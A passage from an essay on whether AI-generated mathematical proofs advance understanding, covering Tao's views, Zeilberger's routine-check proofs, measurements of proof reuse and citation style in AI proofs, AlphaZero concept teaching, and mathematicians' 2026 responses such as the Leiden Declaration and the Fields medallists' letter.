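In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, mathematicians state the theorem in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and connect it to related results. He considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. It also benefits AI, because the models learned from theories that people had already simplified this way.

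For a long time mathematicians hardly needed to distinguish these stages, because work on one usually helped with the others. Someone who solved a hard problem had normally developed a method, trained students in it and explained it in lectures. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress. Tao expects it to become a bad measure if AI companies make it their target, because their systems can add solutions without the methods, trained students and explanations that used to accompany them.

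His point about helpful "friction" concerns the third stage. As a young man he read a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain and filled the margins with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. He might have learned less from a smoother version. But difficult writing can also drive people away, as Thurston thought his own dense papers had helped to do. Friction probably helps when it marks a hard idea and the reader has the background and patience to stay with it.

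### The case for settling for the truth

The strongest reply to these concerns is that many people need to know only that a result is correct. A programmer who tests whether a number is prime gains nothing from knowing why the Riemann hypothesis holds, and a chemist can use a protein's predicted shape without knowing how the protein folds. Campante considers this objection to his view and accepts that something may simply work. He says experts then need to test it, as they test drugs.

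Understanding can also come later. Physicists used Balmer's formula for 28 years before Bohr explained it, and knowing the formula helped him do so. Rejecting correct results until someone can explain them would therefore delay some explanations. This is a good reason to publish such results, even though some may never be explained.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger questions why a proof should be short enough for a person to follow, and has suggested that anything people can prove unaided is fairly trivial. He has long listed his computer as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. In *Theorems for a Price* (1993), he imagined a paper from about 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999, and that certainty would cost $10 billion. He expected most mathematicians to decide that certainty wasn't worth the money.

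Zeilberger likes proofs that reduce a theorem to a routine check. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². The sum is a polynomial in n of degree at most 2, because each term is a linear function of its position. Two such polynomials that agree at three values are identical, so it is enough to check n = 0, 1 and 2, where the sums are 0, 1 and 4.

Someone who understands polynomials can use this method on many other sums, including some with no obvious picture, although it looks even less enlightening than the induction. The sum of the first n squares, for example, needs four checks instead of three. So a proof that seems like blind calculation to one reader can be a general method to another, which supports Zeilberger's view that standards of understanding can change. It gives less support to his view on whether people need to understand at all, since the method is useful only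 to someone who sees why three checks are enough.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind makes a similar historical argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. He adds that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof, as it did for the classification of finite simple groups. He is probably right that such a group can do it, but an AI proof may appear without the community of mathematicians that the classification already had when Gorenstein announced it.

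### Two attempts to measure the difference

Complaints that AI proofs are hard to learn from have mostly been based on impressions. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured one possible cause, how well formal proofs reuse their own parts. An author can prove an intermediate claim once, name it and refer to it later. This saves about 20 steps if a ten-step argument is used three times, but nothing if it is used only once.

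Suppose a proof would take 800 steps with every intermediate claim written out in full wherever it is needed. The author's useful claims reduce this to 400, but naming every repeated piece worth naming would reduce it to 200. The author has halved the proof once when it could have been halved twice, so the share of the available compression is

log₂(800/400) / log₂(800/200) = 1/2

Aryal added up these savings across Mathlib, two human research efforts and 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's public library. Helper programs like `ring` also generate long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author controls, so he recalculated the share for proofs that don't call them.

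| Collection | Share of available compression | Share without helper programs | Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |

So the helper programs explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's proofs name many things that they use only once, and repeat others without naming them.

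These numbers don't measure understanding. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once, and such claims make a proof longer but may help a reader see where it is going. The method counts only exact repetition, so it misses general lemmas that an author applies to several different cases, and these often contain the proof's idea. Mathlib is an unusually demanding comparison because other contributors review and shorten its proofs. Few proofs in any of the collections contain enough repetition for reuse to halve their length.

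In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language, using only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition. They measured overlap as the number of sources cited by both proofs divided by the number cited by at least one. Three runs of Opus had an average overlap of 0.68 with one another but only about 0.37 with Heath.

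About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Proposition 5.18, about ratios, is an extreme case. Euclid's proof uses three earlier theorems, while the AI proof goes back to the definition of proportion and shares no citations with his. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

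This could make a proof harder to learn from, because established theorems package ideas that a reader already knows. But Li and colleagues didn't test any readers. They also found that about 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same route as Euclid's and differed only in how much detail they cited, such as an axiom that he left unstated. They had only one human text, so nobody can tell whether two human authors would overlap by more than 0.37. Ancient geometry is also very different from research mathematics, where proofs depend on large modern theories.

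### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best experimental evidence that people can recover ideas from a machine comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and strong players did not. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from slightly worse alternatives. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero played better after learning from positions that showed it.

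Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same patterns. Nobody described the ideas to them in words. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles per player, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from learning the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which doesn't show that the player knew why it was good. Even so, the players applied what they'd learned to positions they hadn't seen, which is one of the abilities in the working definition.

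The result is more encouraging than Krabbé's experience with the endgame tables, which he compared to reading Estonian, perhaps because AlphaZero has to evaluate positions without a complete list of answers, so its network contains general patterns that people can learn. A prover might contain such patterns too, but outside mathematicians usually have only the finished proof, whereas Schut and colleagues could examine AlphaZero's network and choose short examples to teach from.

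### How mathematicians responded in 2026

The Leiden Declaration, published in June, grew out of a workshop the year before. Its 23 recommendations are for mathematicians, their organisations and funders, and policymakers. Besides disclosure and formal proofs, it asks authors to try to find and credit the sources behind an AI result. It also says that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. According to Li and colleagues, it describes the purpose of proof as both certainty and understanding.

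The Fields medallists' letter followed on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its fluid proof. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the signatories, who include Tao, called the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* printed the full text in Romanian. In it, the signatories explain that famous problems have served as landmarks, and that a solution used to be a sure sign that someone had found new ideas, which others then studied and simplified over a long period. By 18 September more than 7,000 people had signed.

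On 21 September OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the fluid proof had now solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company had asked several mathematicians to form an external board, but they set up the independent Advisory Group instead, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group has nine unpaid members, including Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. It will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly and promises to publish its recommendations, but it has no power over what a company does. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the new results.

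OpenAI has since published hundreds of manuscripts. Aryal reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations. Explaining the results is a separate job, and Park wants mathematical institutes to pay people to do it. He proposes "comprehension residencies", in which a mathematician would reconstruct and simplify an important machine proof and be expected to produce an explanation instead of a new theorem.
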